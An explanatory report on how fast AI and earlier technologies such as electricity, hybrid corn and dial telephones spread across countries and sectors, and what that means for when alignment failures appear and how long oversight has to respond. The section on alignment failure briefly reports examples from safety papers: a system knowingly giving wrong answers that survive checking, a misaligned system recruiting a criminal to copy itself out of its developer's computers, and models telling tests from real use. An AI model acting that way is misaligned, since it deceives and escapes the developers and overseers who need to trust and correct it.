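# How fast AI reaches different sectors, and what the differences mean for safety

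## What the gap between capability and deployment is

An AI system can often do a kind of work before most people in that field rely on it, and the delay varies greatly between sectors. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), a news report on the company's share prospectus. In October, Microsoft published a study in which its diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult simulated cases, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference works. Even with that score, Microsoft's next step is a further study, in a Boston hospital, for which it gave no start date, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026).

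Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone relies on it for real work. Deployment is its use in real work, where its errors have consequences. Deployment comes in degrees. For example, AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, but engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Some of what looks like slow deployment may be missing capability. Microsoft's simulation did not measure treatment quality or what happened to patients, so nobody yet knows how well the system would do on a ward. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an older example. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. The exam tests knowledge of the law far more than the skills of legal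 practice, which are much harder to test in a standard format, so the score was poor evidence that the model could do a lawyer's job. Software tests are closer to the actual job, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works.

### From invention to diffusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes four stages, often conflated, by which a laboratory discovery changes an industry. Invention is the development of a new method, such as the large language model, a program that learns to produce text from vast numbers of examples. Product development, which the essay calls innovation, turns the method into something a person or business can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a sector or a whole economy.

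The steps from capability to deployment run at different speeds. A developer can make a new model available on a billion phones in a day, but nothing else changes until users change their habits. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to connect it to patient records, train its staff and decide who signs the diagnosis. Economists call this work co-invention. It includes the changes to processes, skills, buildings and software that users must devise before they benefit from a general technology. The most co-invention is needed for a general purpose technology, which is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Each industry has to do its own co-invention, which is one reason a single technology can reach two industries decades apart.

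The steps also feed back into one another. Early users find faults, developers fix them, and more cautious buyers then adopt the improved product. This cycle takes longer where a mistake can injure someone, because nobody can responsibly run thousands of trials on the public to find faults.

### The S-shaped curve

Plot the share of firms using a new technology against time and the result usually resembles a stretched letter S. The line creeps along the bottom for a while, climbs steeply, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The usual mathematical description is the logistic curve:

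F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of firms using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the time when the share reaches half of that ceiling, and b sets the speed. Suppose every firm eventually adopts, half have done so by year 10, and b is 0.5 per year. Then fewer than 1% of firms use the technology at the start, about 8% after five years, 50% after ten and 92% after fifteen. An observer in year 5 would see few firms using the technology, even though half would be using it five years later.

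There are two common explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In the first, firms copy other firms, so adoption is slow when there are few adopters to copy and slow again when few firms are left to persuade. In the second, firms differ in how much they stand to gain, with most near the middle of the range. As the technology gets cheaper or better, it becomes profitable for a few firms, then for the many in the middle, and then for the rest. Both explanations produce an S-curve, so the shape alone isn't enough to determine why a sector was slow.

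The early part of the curve also can't show where it will level off. If two sectors have the same b and 2% of firms in each use AI, but one is heading for a ceiling of 20% and the other for 100%, their growth rates differ by only about 8%, which a survey could easily miss. Anyone who projects a sector's future AI use from its first few years has to assume a ceiling, and the projection depends heavily on that assumption.

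The curve also depends on what the vertical axis measures. If it shows the share of firms using AI, a firm that drafts one email a month with AI counts the same as a firm that runs its accounts on it. Intensity of use is the share of their work that adopters do with the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If workers had adopted it at the same rate as adults in general, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week using it.

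The choice of measure can reverse a comparison of how fast two technologies spread. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, states that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. This is right if adoption is measured by the number of users. Personal computers took three years from the first mass-market product to reach 20% of American adults, while generative AI reached 40% within two. The Knight essay objects that this comparison leaves out hours of use and the high price of early computers, and that a measure including them might show AI spreading more slowly. Both claims can be true, because the report's comparison covers only the number of users.

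### Where the clock starts and stops

An adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention, or from some other stated starting point, to its use in a given country, sector or firm. The phrase "some other stated starting point" matters more than it may seem to. Imagine an invented trade, surveyors who inspect houses and write reports on their condition, and an AI method that can draft such reports:

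- In year 0 researchers publish the method.
- In year 4 a model first drafts reports as well as a competent surveyor does, in a test.
- In year 5 a company sells the first product.
- In year 6 the first firm uses the product for paying customers.
- In year 10 half of all firms use it.
- In year 15 AI drafts half of all reports.

One history gives nine different lags, in years:

| Clock starts at | First user | Half of firms | Half of the work |
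|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| First adequate performance | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| First product | 1 | 5 | 10 |

By choosing different start and end points, a writer can truthfully report a gap of 2 years to show that AI spreads quickly, or 15 years to show that it spreads slowly. This choice is most misleading in comparisons between sectors. If a writer times software from the first product to the first user, and medicine from invention to use in half of the work, medicine will look fifteen times slower even if both sectors moved at the same pace.

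Which cell to use depends on the purpose. The first column is relevant to the earliest possible harm, and the last to harm across the whole trade. A bad report can hurt a surveyor's client as soon as the first firm uses the product. "First adequate performance" is the most natural starting point for a gap between capability and deployment, but it is also the hardest to put a date on, because people disagree about which test is close enough to the job.

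### Alignment failure, plain error and misuse

Different kinds of harm from AI systems call for different responses. In an alignment failure, an AI system pursues something that its developer or user did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a system that confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that hold up when people check them. The paper uses "knows" very broadly, to include a bias that training has built into the model like an instinct, even if the model is not trying to hide anything. The paper's own term, misalignment, is narrower than the definition above because it covers only harm that goes against the developer's intent, not the user's.

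In a plain error, the system does harm simply by getting something wrong. Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the tool relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. The test data included that information, but in live use it would arrive too late to help.

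Misuse is using an AI system to cause harm on purpose, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack a power company.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap at the edges. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. Bengio and colleagues draw the lines differently, grouping unreliable systems and loss of human control under "malfunctions", separate from malicious use. For the study of sectors, it is better to keep error and alignment failure apart because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and introducing a system in stages, works well against errors because there is no adversary. It works less well on a system that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to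 tell tests from real use.

Slow adoption gives a sector little protection from misuse, because a criminal with an AI model can attack a hospital that has never bought any AI. Errors and alignment failures cause harm only after someone has put a system to work, but the harm may fall on a sector other than the one that adopted it. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text) may introduce a fault into a software firm's product, and the fault may then affect a clinic that uses the product.

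### The two safety questions

If AI reaches sectors at different times, where alignment failures first appear depends partly on each sector's exposure, meaning the amount of AI activity that could produce a failure, such as the number of actions agents take. The number of failures people observe is roughly the exposure times the rate of failure per action times the chance that somebody notices. A sector can therefore have the most observed failures because it uses AI heavily, because its tasks make bad behaviour more likely, or because it keeps good records. The count also doesn't measure harm, since a thousand failures in draft code that engineers discard may do less damage than one failure in a hospital.

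The other question is how much time regulators, companies and professions would have to respond through oversight, the means by which people detect, correct and prevent harmful AI behaviour. Oversight ranges from a user reading a draft before sending it to a law banning a use altogether. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in timing it. Rules that come too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Uneven adoption could ease this dilemma if people in slow sectors learned from failures in fast ones. The failures would have to be similar enough for the lessons to apply, and the slow sectors would have to stay slow long enough for people to learn them.

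Informed people disagree about how much time there will be to react to advances in AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts decades. It argues that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that regulators already slow deployment where mistakes could do serious harm, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices in the United States. On this view, sudden progress in the laboratory need not mean sudden danger outside it. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate AI research and that progress will then accelerate itself, leaving "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They add that the further a system's abilities exceed people's own, the harder it is for them to supervise it.

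The two views meet most directly in AI laboratories, because a company that uses its current model to build its next one is developing and deploying AI at the same time. The slow passage from laboratory to industry that the Knight essay describes hardly applies there. According to Europa Press, Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk that the company's data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. Whether the rest of the economy has decades to adapt may depend on how far trouble can spread from the laboratories, which adopt AI early.

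Each kind of available evidence answers only part of these questions. Statistics on older technologies, some going back to 1800, show how long many completed adoption lags lasted, but those technologies, such as the steam engine, had no aims that could diverge from their owners'. Economic models can explain why one sector adopts before another, but not when. Surveys and payment records count the firms that have adopted AI, usually with little detail about what they let it do. Usage logs from AI companies have that detail, but only for those companies' own customers. Case histories from medicine or transport show what slows adoption, but each covers a single sector. Incident records come closest to showing where failures appear first, but they don't count the actions that went well, and they omit failures that nobody noticed or reported. The history of safety rules shows how long lawmakers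 took to respond to earlier hazards, most of which changed more slowly than AI does. To find where failures appear first, a researcher has to compare incident records with how much AI is used in each sector. Estimating how much time there is to respond requires comparing the speed of diffusion with the speed of rule-making.

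## Cross-country statistics on adoption lags since 1800

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from the steamship to the internet, in 166 countries, and found that on average countries adopted them 45 years after their invention. They wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, and concluded that the timing of adoption accounts for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head. Their 45-year figure is often cited for how long technologies take to spread, and is easy to misread as the time a technology takes to become common within an economy, which they did not set out to measure.

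### How a curve gives an arrival date

Surveys of the share of firms using a technology exist for only a few technologies and countries, so nobody can draw S-curves for most of the world. Yearly totals, such as the tonnage of steamships, the kilowatt-hours of electricity or the number of personal computers, are much easier to find. These totals combine how many people use a technology with how much each person uses it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that they don't follow the S-shaped logistic curve.

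On a logarithmic scale, the totals tend to climb steeply at first and then more and more gently. For any one technology, the curves of different countries have much the same shape. Some lie further to the right, because the technology arrived later, and some lie lower, because the country uses less of it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simple version of the equation, which in plainer symbols is:

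y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D) + e

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in a country in year t, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term a moves the whole curve up or down and reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. The term b is steady long-run growth, c is the strength of the bend, and e is the part the equation doesn't explain. Comin and Hobijn let a and D differ between countries but assume b and c are the same everywhere for a given technology. Their full equation also adjusts for income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

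Researchers can infer D from the bend in the curve. When a technology has been in a country for s years, the amount in use grows at a rate of b + c/s. If b is 0.02 and c is 1, growth is 22% a year five years after arrival, 7% after 20 years and 4% after 50. A researcher who finds 7% growth in 1920 would therefore infer that the technology arrived in 1900. Doubling the amount in use in every year would raise a but would not change the growth rates or the inferred date.

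In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), a longer draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn first fit the equation to data from the United States, which they trust most. They then keep the American values of b and c and estimate a and D for every other country. For steam and motor ships, this gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They measure lags from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent, so the American lag is 25 years. Japan had more tonnage than Argentina despite starting later, which is why the equation needs separate terms for timing and amount.

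The model treats a technology as a series of improving versions, and D measures how far the best version in use in a country trails behind the newest one in the world. "Arrival" is therefore a loose word for what D measures, because a country can have a long lag even if a few of its people were among the first users. For example, lags for electricity are counted from 1882, when a commercial power station opened in New York. Americans were using electricity from the start, yet the estimated American lag is 20 years.

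The method also fails often, giving a usable estimate for only 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. Most of the other estimates implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. This happened where the data were noisy or began long after the technology arrived, and in some African countries where civil war or decolonisation had disrupted the adoption curve. Discarding these cases may make the average lag too long, because it removes estimates that are far too early but keeps many that are too late.

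### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

Later studies have added technologies without changing the average much. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, cover 25 technologies in 139 countries and find an average lag of 42 years. They also test the assumption that countries share the same bend by letting c vary between them. In 94% of cases they cannot reject the common value, although a test on noisy data would rarely reject it. Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, add electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile networks. They find an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies. The three studies share a method and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would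 be.

The table gives average lags in years for seven of the technologies. The last column has Comin and Hobijn's estimates for the United States alone.

| Technology | Clock starts | Comin and Hobijn (draft) | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 110 | 119 | 25 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 46 | 51 | 35 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 47 | 49 | 20 |
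| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 36 | 39 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | – | 2 | – |

Newer technologies have much shorter adoption lags, and the lags have fallen fastest in the countries that used to wait longest. Comin and Mestieri compare 17 rich countries with the rest of the world. For a technology invented in 1820, their fitted trends imply a typical lag of about 37 years in the 17 countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1970, the lags are about 12 and 16 years.

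Adoption lags shrank, but the gap in how intensively countries used new technologies widened. After allowing for differences in income, the same trends imply that countries outside the Western group used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as the Western group once it had arrived, and one invented in 1970 only about 26% as intensively. The date of invention explains just 11% of the variation in intensity among the non-Western countries, so many technologies depart from the trend. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, compares steamships with personal computers. Steamships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while personal computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. But relative to the size of the economy, Britain had about 2.5 times as much steamship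 tonnage as Indonesia, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged.

Fink and colleagues think the gap may now be closing. In their estimates, developing economies use 4G networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones, and mobile networks introduced since 1990 show convergence as a group. However, they measure use of these networks by counting the people who live within range of a signal, some of whom may not own a phone, so the figures are better evidence about coverage than about use.

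### Years behind the United States

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses a second method, which needs no equation for the shape of the curve. It takes the amount of a technology per person in a country and finds the year when the United States last had the same amount. In 1990, for example, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

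Usage lags can be long even when a technology arrives early. In 1990, 70 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T. The average usage lag for electricity was 46 years in 1950, 52 in 1970 and 58 in 1990. The set of countries changed a little between those dates, but there is no sign that the average country was catching up.

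The economist David Weil argued that countries must differ less in technology than in income, because producers in India use computers and mobile phones just as Americans do. Comin and colleagues reply that it matters how many of these devices producers use, as well as whether they use them at all.

The method cannot detect long lags for young technologies. The average usage lag was 9 years for the internet in 2002, compared with 66 years for cars in 1990. But the internet, dated from 1983, was only 19 years old in 2002, so no country could have been more than 19 years behind. Comin and colleagues say it was too early to tell whether the small gaps would last. The same limit would apply to any early comparison of countries' use of generative AI.

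### Why 45 years is not a forecast for AI

Historical adoption lags are measured from a technology's invention, whereas the gap between capability and deployment starts when a system can do the job. The steamboat was patented in 1788, long before steamships could compete on most routes, so the 118-year average for ships includes a great deal of engineering as well as slow adoption. The two can't be separated in the historical data. Adding 45 years to the invention of the large language model therefore doesn't show that a country such as the United States will not make serious use of it until the 2060s.

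The type of event used as the starting date also varies between technologies. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, and its average lag is 2 years. They date electric cars from a prototype that General Motors developed in 1973, and the average lag is 37 years. Some of this difference must come from dating one technology from a finished product and the other from an experiment. Anyone measuring AI's adoption lag has the same choice, for example between the first neural networks and the release of ChatGPT.

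The measured lag ends when a technology reaches a country, whichever industry uses it first. The data therefore don't show when other industries adopted it, though electricity and computers took many more years to spread from one industry to another within a single country. The closest these data come to comparing sectors is in medicine. Comin and Mestieri find average lags of 14 years for kidney transplants, 19 for liver transplants and 13 for heart surgery, compared with 14 for personal computers. These figures are weak evidence that hospitals adopt new methods as fast as offices do, because only 16 to 24 countries have usable figures for each procedure, against 62 for computers, and a country's adoption curve can begin long before most patients who need an operation can get one.

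The average is also a poor guide to adoption lags in a rich country. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the mean lag is 47 years but the median is 35, because some very long lags pull up the mean. American lags are shorter still, at 8 years for personal computers and 5 for the internet. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 18%. The standard deviation is 39 years, almost as large as the mean, so even a perfect average over past technologies would be little help in predicting the lag for the next one.

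Every technology in the sample succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with records from both rich and poor countries, and they assume that these represent all technologies invented in the period. A device that buyers tried and abandoned would have no lag to measure. The data therefore can't show how likely a technology is to come into lasting use, or what share of the work in a sector it will eventually do, and both are open questions for many uses of AI.

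### What the shortening of lags implies

Comin and Hobijn estimate that the average adoption lag is 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. They add that the trend "cannot go on forever". At that rate, the lag would fall from 8 years for the internet to zero for a technology invented in about 2002. Comin and Mestieri use a percentage decline, which never reaches zero, but neither trend is a reason to expect the next technology to follow it.

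Part of the recent shortening may come from the way Comin and Hobijn chose their sample. Their data end in 2003, and they include a country only if it has more than ten yearly figures for a technology. A country whose internet records began in 1998 would have had only six, so it would have been left out of the average. Almost all the estimated lags are 20 years or less for mobile phones and 11 years or less for the internet, which is about as long as the rule allows. The averages for new technologies therefore leave out late adopters that the averages for older technologies include. This cannot explain the whole trend, because ships, cars and passenger aircraft all had at least a century for long lags to appear, and the average lag still fell from 118 years for ships to 46 for cars and 34 for passenger aircraft.

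AI now reaches countries with almost no delay. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. This comparison overstates the difference, because it counts from launch to first users for ChatGPT but from invention to an adoption date inferred from a curve for the older technologies. Still, people in a country with internet access can use a new model without waiting for goods to be shipped or infrastructure to be built.

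Over two centuries, new technologies reached poorer countries sooner and sooner, but those countries fell further behind in how much they used them. The causes of this pattern may not apply to differences between sectors, such as hospitals and software firms in the same city. Still, the pattern shows that quick arrival doesn't guarantee quick or equal use, so we can't infer that every sector will soon depend on AI to the same degree just because everyone can now get it on the same day.

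The loss of the arrival lag matters more directly for oversight. A government whose country adopted cars or aircraft late could study decades of accidents and rules abroad before it had many of its own. With AI, the first users in a late-adopting country may get the same model in the same week as the first users in the country that built it.

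## How long earlier technologies took to spread from industry to industry

Electricity reached the United States in about 1902 by the cross-country estimates, but American factories still ran mostly on steam then. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of the change from steam to electric power, reports that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, just under 25% in 1909, over 53% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. If the share rose steadily between 1909 and 1919, it passed half in about 1918, some 35 years after a manufacturer probably first used a motor to run a machine.

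### Electricity in American factories

Before electricity, most factories had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned from morning to night even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

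The first factories to replace a steam engine with a large electric motor used the motor to turn the same shafts. They kept the belts, the pulleys and the rows of machines, so they could mainly save part of the cost of power, which was already small. Fuel was 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, and even the better electric systems that followed typically cut coal use by only 20% to 25%, so the fuel saving lowered total costs by less than 1%. In a large plant the swap could lose money, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and large amounts of electricity were expensive or unavailable.

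Electric motors were profitable in a few trades from the start. Printers, clothing makers and textile mills wanted clean, steady and easily controlled power, and in 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of the motor capacity in American manufacturing. Electricity could also bring power from a distance. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, used electricity from a dam upriver to run 1,200 looms from one motor in its basement, but shafts and belts still carried the power from the motor to the looms.

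In the 1890s some engineers began to divide the long shafts into shorter ones. General Electric fitted its works at Schenectady, New York, with 43 motors, each turning a fairly short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could stop a department that had no work, or run one department overnight without turning every shaft in the plant. They could also put workshops in separate wings, which belts from the main building could not easily reach. This arrangement, called group drive, remained common through the First World War.

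The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, and redesigning the factory around it. Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, so materials travelled shorter distances. The space under the roof was free for cranes. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, and some had skylights. Machines ran at a steadier speed because no belts slipped, and when a motor failed only one machine stopped. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers using electric drive often got 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were enthusiasts' reports to an engineering society, and nobody had run a controlled comparison. Still, even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than the fuel saving.

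Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, was used by a few manufacturers before 1900 but became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. This was partly because of the cost of motors, since unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. A motor shared by a group only has to meet the group's average load plus a margin, because the machines rarely all reach peak load at once, whereas a separate motor must meet its own machine's peak. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Cheap electricity from utilities also came late. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on power generated on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied most of the power.

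*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay in electricity's benefits mainly to old factories. Before the 1920s it rarely paid to replace a plant that still worked, so firms didn't get the full benefits of electricity until they built new ones. Some owners waited much longer, and one shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its shafts until 1962.

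Productivity followed the redesign of factories more closely than the first purchase of electric motors. David and Wright report that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. They credit other changes as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, hourly wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers had new reasons to reorganise work.

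The economic historian Paul David compared the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, with the computer, because the benefits of both were slow to appear in productivity statistics. His comparison has become a standard argument for patience with new technologies, but it relies heavily on evidence from the United States. Solomou, in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, used data on factory electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity, with gains varying widely between countries and industries. The American case is therefore good evidence that reorganisation can take decades, but weaker evidence that a large payoff always follows.

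### How evenly electricity and computers spread

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the spread of electricity across 15 American manufacturing industries with the spread of information technology across 62 sectors. They measured electricity by its share of each industry's horsepower, and information technology by the share of computers and software in each sector's equipment, buildings and other fixed assets. They counted each technology's spread from the year the median sector reached 1%, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Electrification levelled off in 1929, about 35 years after its start. Information technology was still spreading when their data ended, more than 30 years after its start.

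Researchers who compared electricity with computing concluded that electricity spread across industries faster and more evenly. Industries differed most in their use of electricity around 1919, after which the laggards partly caught up. Computing made up more than 5% of capital in six sectors by 1975, while some other sectors did not adopt it substantially until after 1985, so the leaders were at least ten years ahead of the slowest.

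The difference in how evenly electricity and computers spread is probably smaller than it looks. Fifteen kinds of factory have more in common than 62 sectors drawn from the whole economy, so we would expect them to adopt any technology at more similar rates. The two measures also have different upper limits. Electricity can supply nearly all of a factory's power, but computers will never make up most of a railway's capital, however much the railway uses them.

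When sectors follow S-curves with different starting dates, the gap between them widens and then narrows. If two sectors follow identical curves with b at 0.5 per year, and one starts five years after the other, the gap is 7 percentage points when the leader is at 8%. It grows to 55 points when the leader reaches 78%, and shrinks back to 7 when the laggard reaches 92%. So if the gap in AI use between, say, software and hospitals widened, we could infer little from that about whether hospitals will eventually catch up.

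Sectors that were early to adopt electricity or computing usually stayed near the front. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between industries' electricity rankings in 1889 and 1929 was 0.64, and between sectors' computing rankings in 1961 and 2001 it was 0.56. Both figures are low enough to allow many exceptions.

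Computing took surprisingly long to spread, given how far its price fell. Relative to other prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the falling price may have slowed adoption, since a buyer who expects a much cheaper machine next year has a reason to wait. A firm deciding whether to build its procedures around this year's AI model could have the same reason to wait.

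A technology can spread slowly even when it requires little reorganisation, if its benefit is small. Devine points out that factories could switch from water to steam without changing how they distributed power or arranged their machines. Yet water power declined more gradually than steam later did, even though switching from steam to electricity required much more change. Manufacturers chose steam mainly for its direct cost and because it was available at any site and in any season, so a mill on a reliable river probably had little to gain from it.

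Steam engines made up around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900, but electricity had overtaken them by 1920. Industries gave up steam at very different rates. The rank correlation between their reliance on steam in 1899 and in 1939 was only 0.26, and most of the industries that switched to electricity quickly had been heavy users of steam. So heavy investment in an old technology did not always slow an industry's switch to a new one, perhaps because the heavy steam users used the most power and had the most to gain from a better source.

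### Hybrid corn

Iowa farmers took up hybrid corn within a few years, and they did not have to reorganise much to plant it. The seed, made by crossing selected inbred lines, yielded about 20% more than ordinary varieties. The biologist Donald Jones found a practical way to produce it in 1918, and experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana first distributed their hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. Hybrids covered 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940.

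In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each of 31 states. He described each state by the date it reached 10% of its ceiling, the speed b, and the ceiling K. On a logistic curve, the halfway point comes 2.2/b years after the 10% date, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The last column below applies that rule to his estimates.

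| State | 10% of ceiling | Speed (b) | Ceiling | Half of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 1938 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 91% | 1940 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 1945 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 1948 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 1952 |

Georgia reached its halfway point about 14 years after Iowa, and caution among southern farmers probably doesn't explain most of that delay. About 12 of those years passed before Georgia reached even 10% of its ceiling, and slower uptake after that added only about two.

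Griliches argued that suppliers were mostly responsible for the late start. He called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to produce separate hybrids for each climate, and farmers in the South had no satisfactory ones before the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to places where farmers grew the most corn per square mile. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region around Iowa and Illinois, salesmen who called on individual farms sold almost 90% of the seed. That method was too expensive in the South, where farms were smaller and more isolated. A sector that seems reluctant to adopt a technology may not yet have a suitable product available.

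Once suitable seed was available, profit explained much of the difference in how fast states adopted hybrid corn. A 20% gain in yield adds more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land, and more in total on a large farm. Yields before hybrids and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. Measures of farmers' standard of living and capital explained no significant further variation, although capital was so closely tied to farm size that the data could not clearly separate their effects.

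Later work complicates this account. In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch argues that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led many of the farmers who followed the first adopters to switch to hybrid corn, so the weather may partly explain Iowa's rapid adoption. *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* compares states' adoption of hybrid corn, tractors, computers and heart attack treatments, and finds that some states were consistent in adopting new technologies. The profitability of corn can hardly explain how readily a state's hospitals adopted new treatments decades later, so local habits or institutions probably matter as well.

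### Telephone switching

A farmer who bought hybrid seed could go on farming much as before, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had to change much of its business to automate its exchanges. Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to connect calls automatically.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to examine why AT&T took so long to follow others in adopting dial telephones. AT&T's network, the Bell System, got its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, so it reached half in about 1936. The last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, converted in 1978.

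Making automatic telephone equipment good enough took much of the first 30 years. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s brought no worthwhile savings, and the equipment did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. Managers also preferred operators because they valued their flexibility and intelligence and thought automatic systems pushed work onto the customer, according to an economic history from the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank.

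Operators' work was also tied to almost everything else the company did. They timed calls for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers who were having trouble. In large cities each exchange had a name, which callers could say to an operator but could not enter on a dial with only numbers. AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial so that callers could dial the start of the name. The company also needed new telephones and directories, and sometimes new buildings. Customers had to learn to dial, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

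Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that a task is harder to automate the more it interacts with other tasks. Early adopters of business computing faced the same problem. When the US Internal Revenue Service brought in computers in the 1960s, it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from branch offices to central ones. Shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s needed inventory software, and they needed suppliers to print the codes on their packages.

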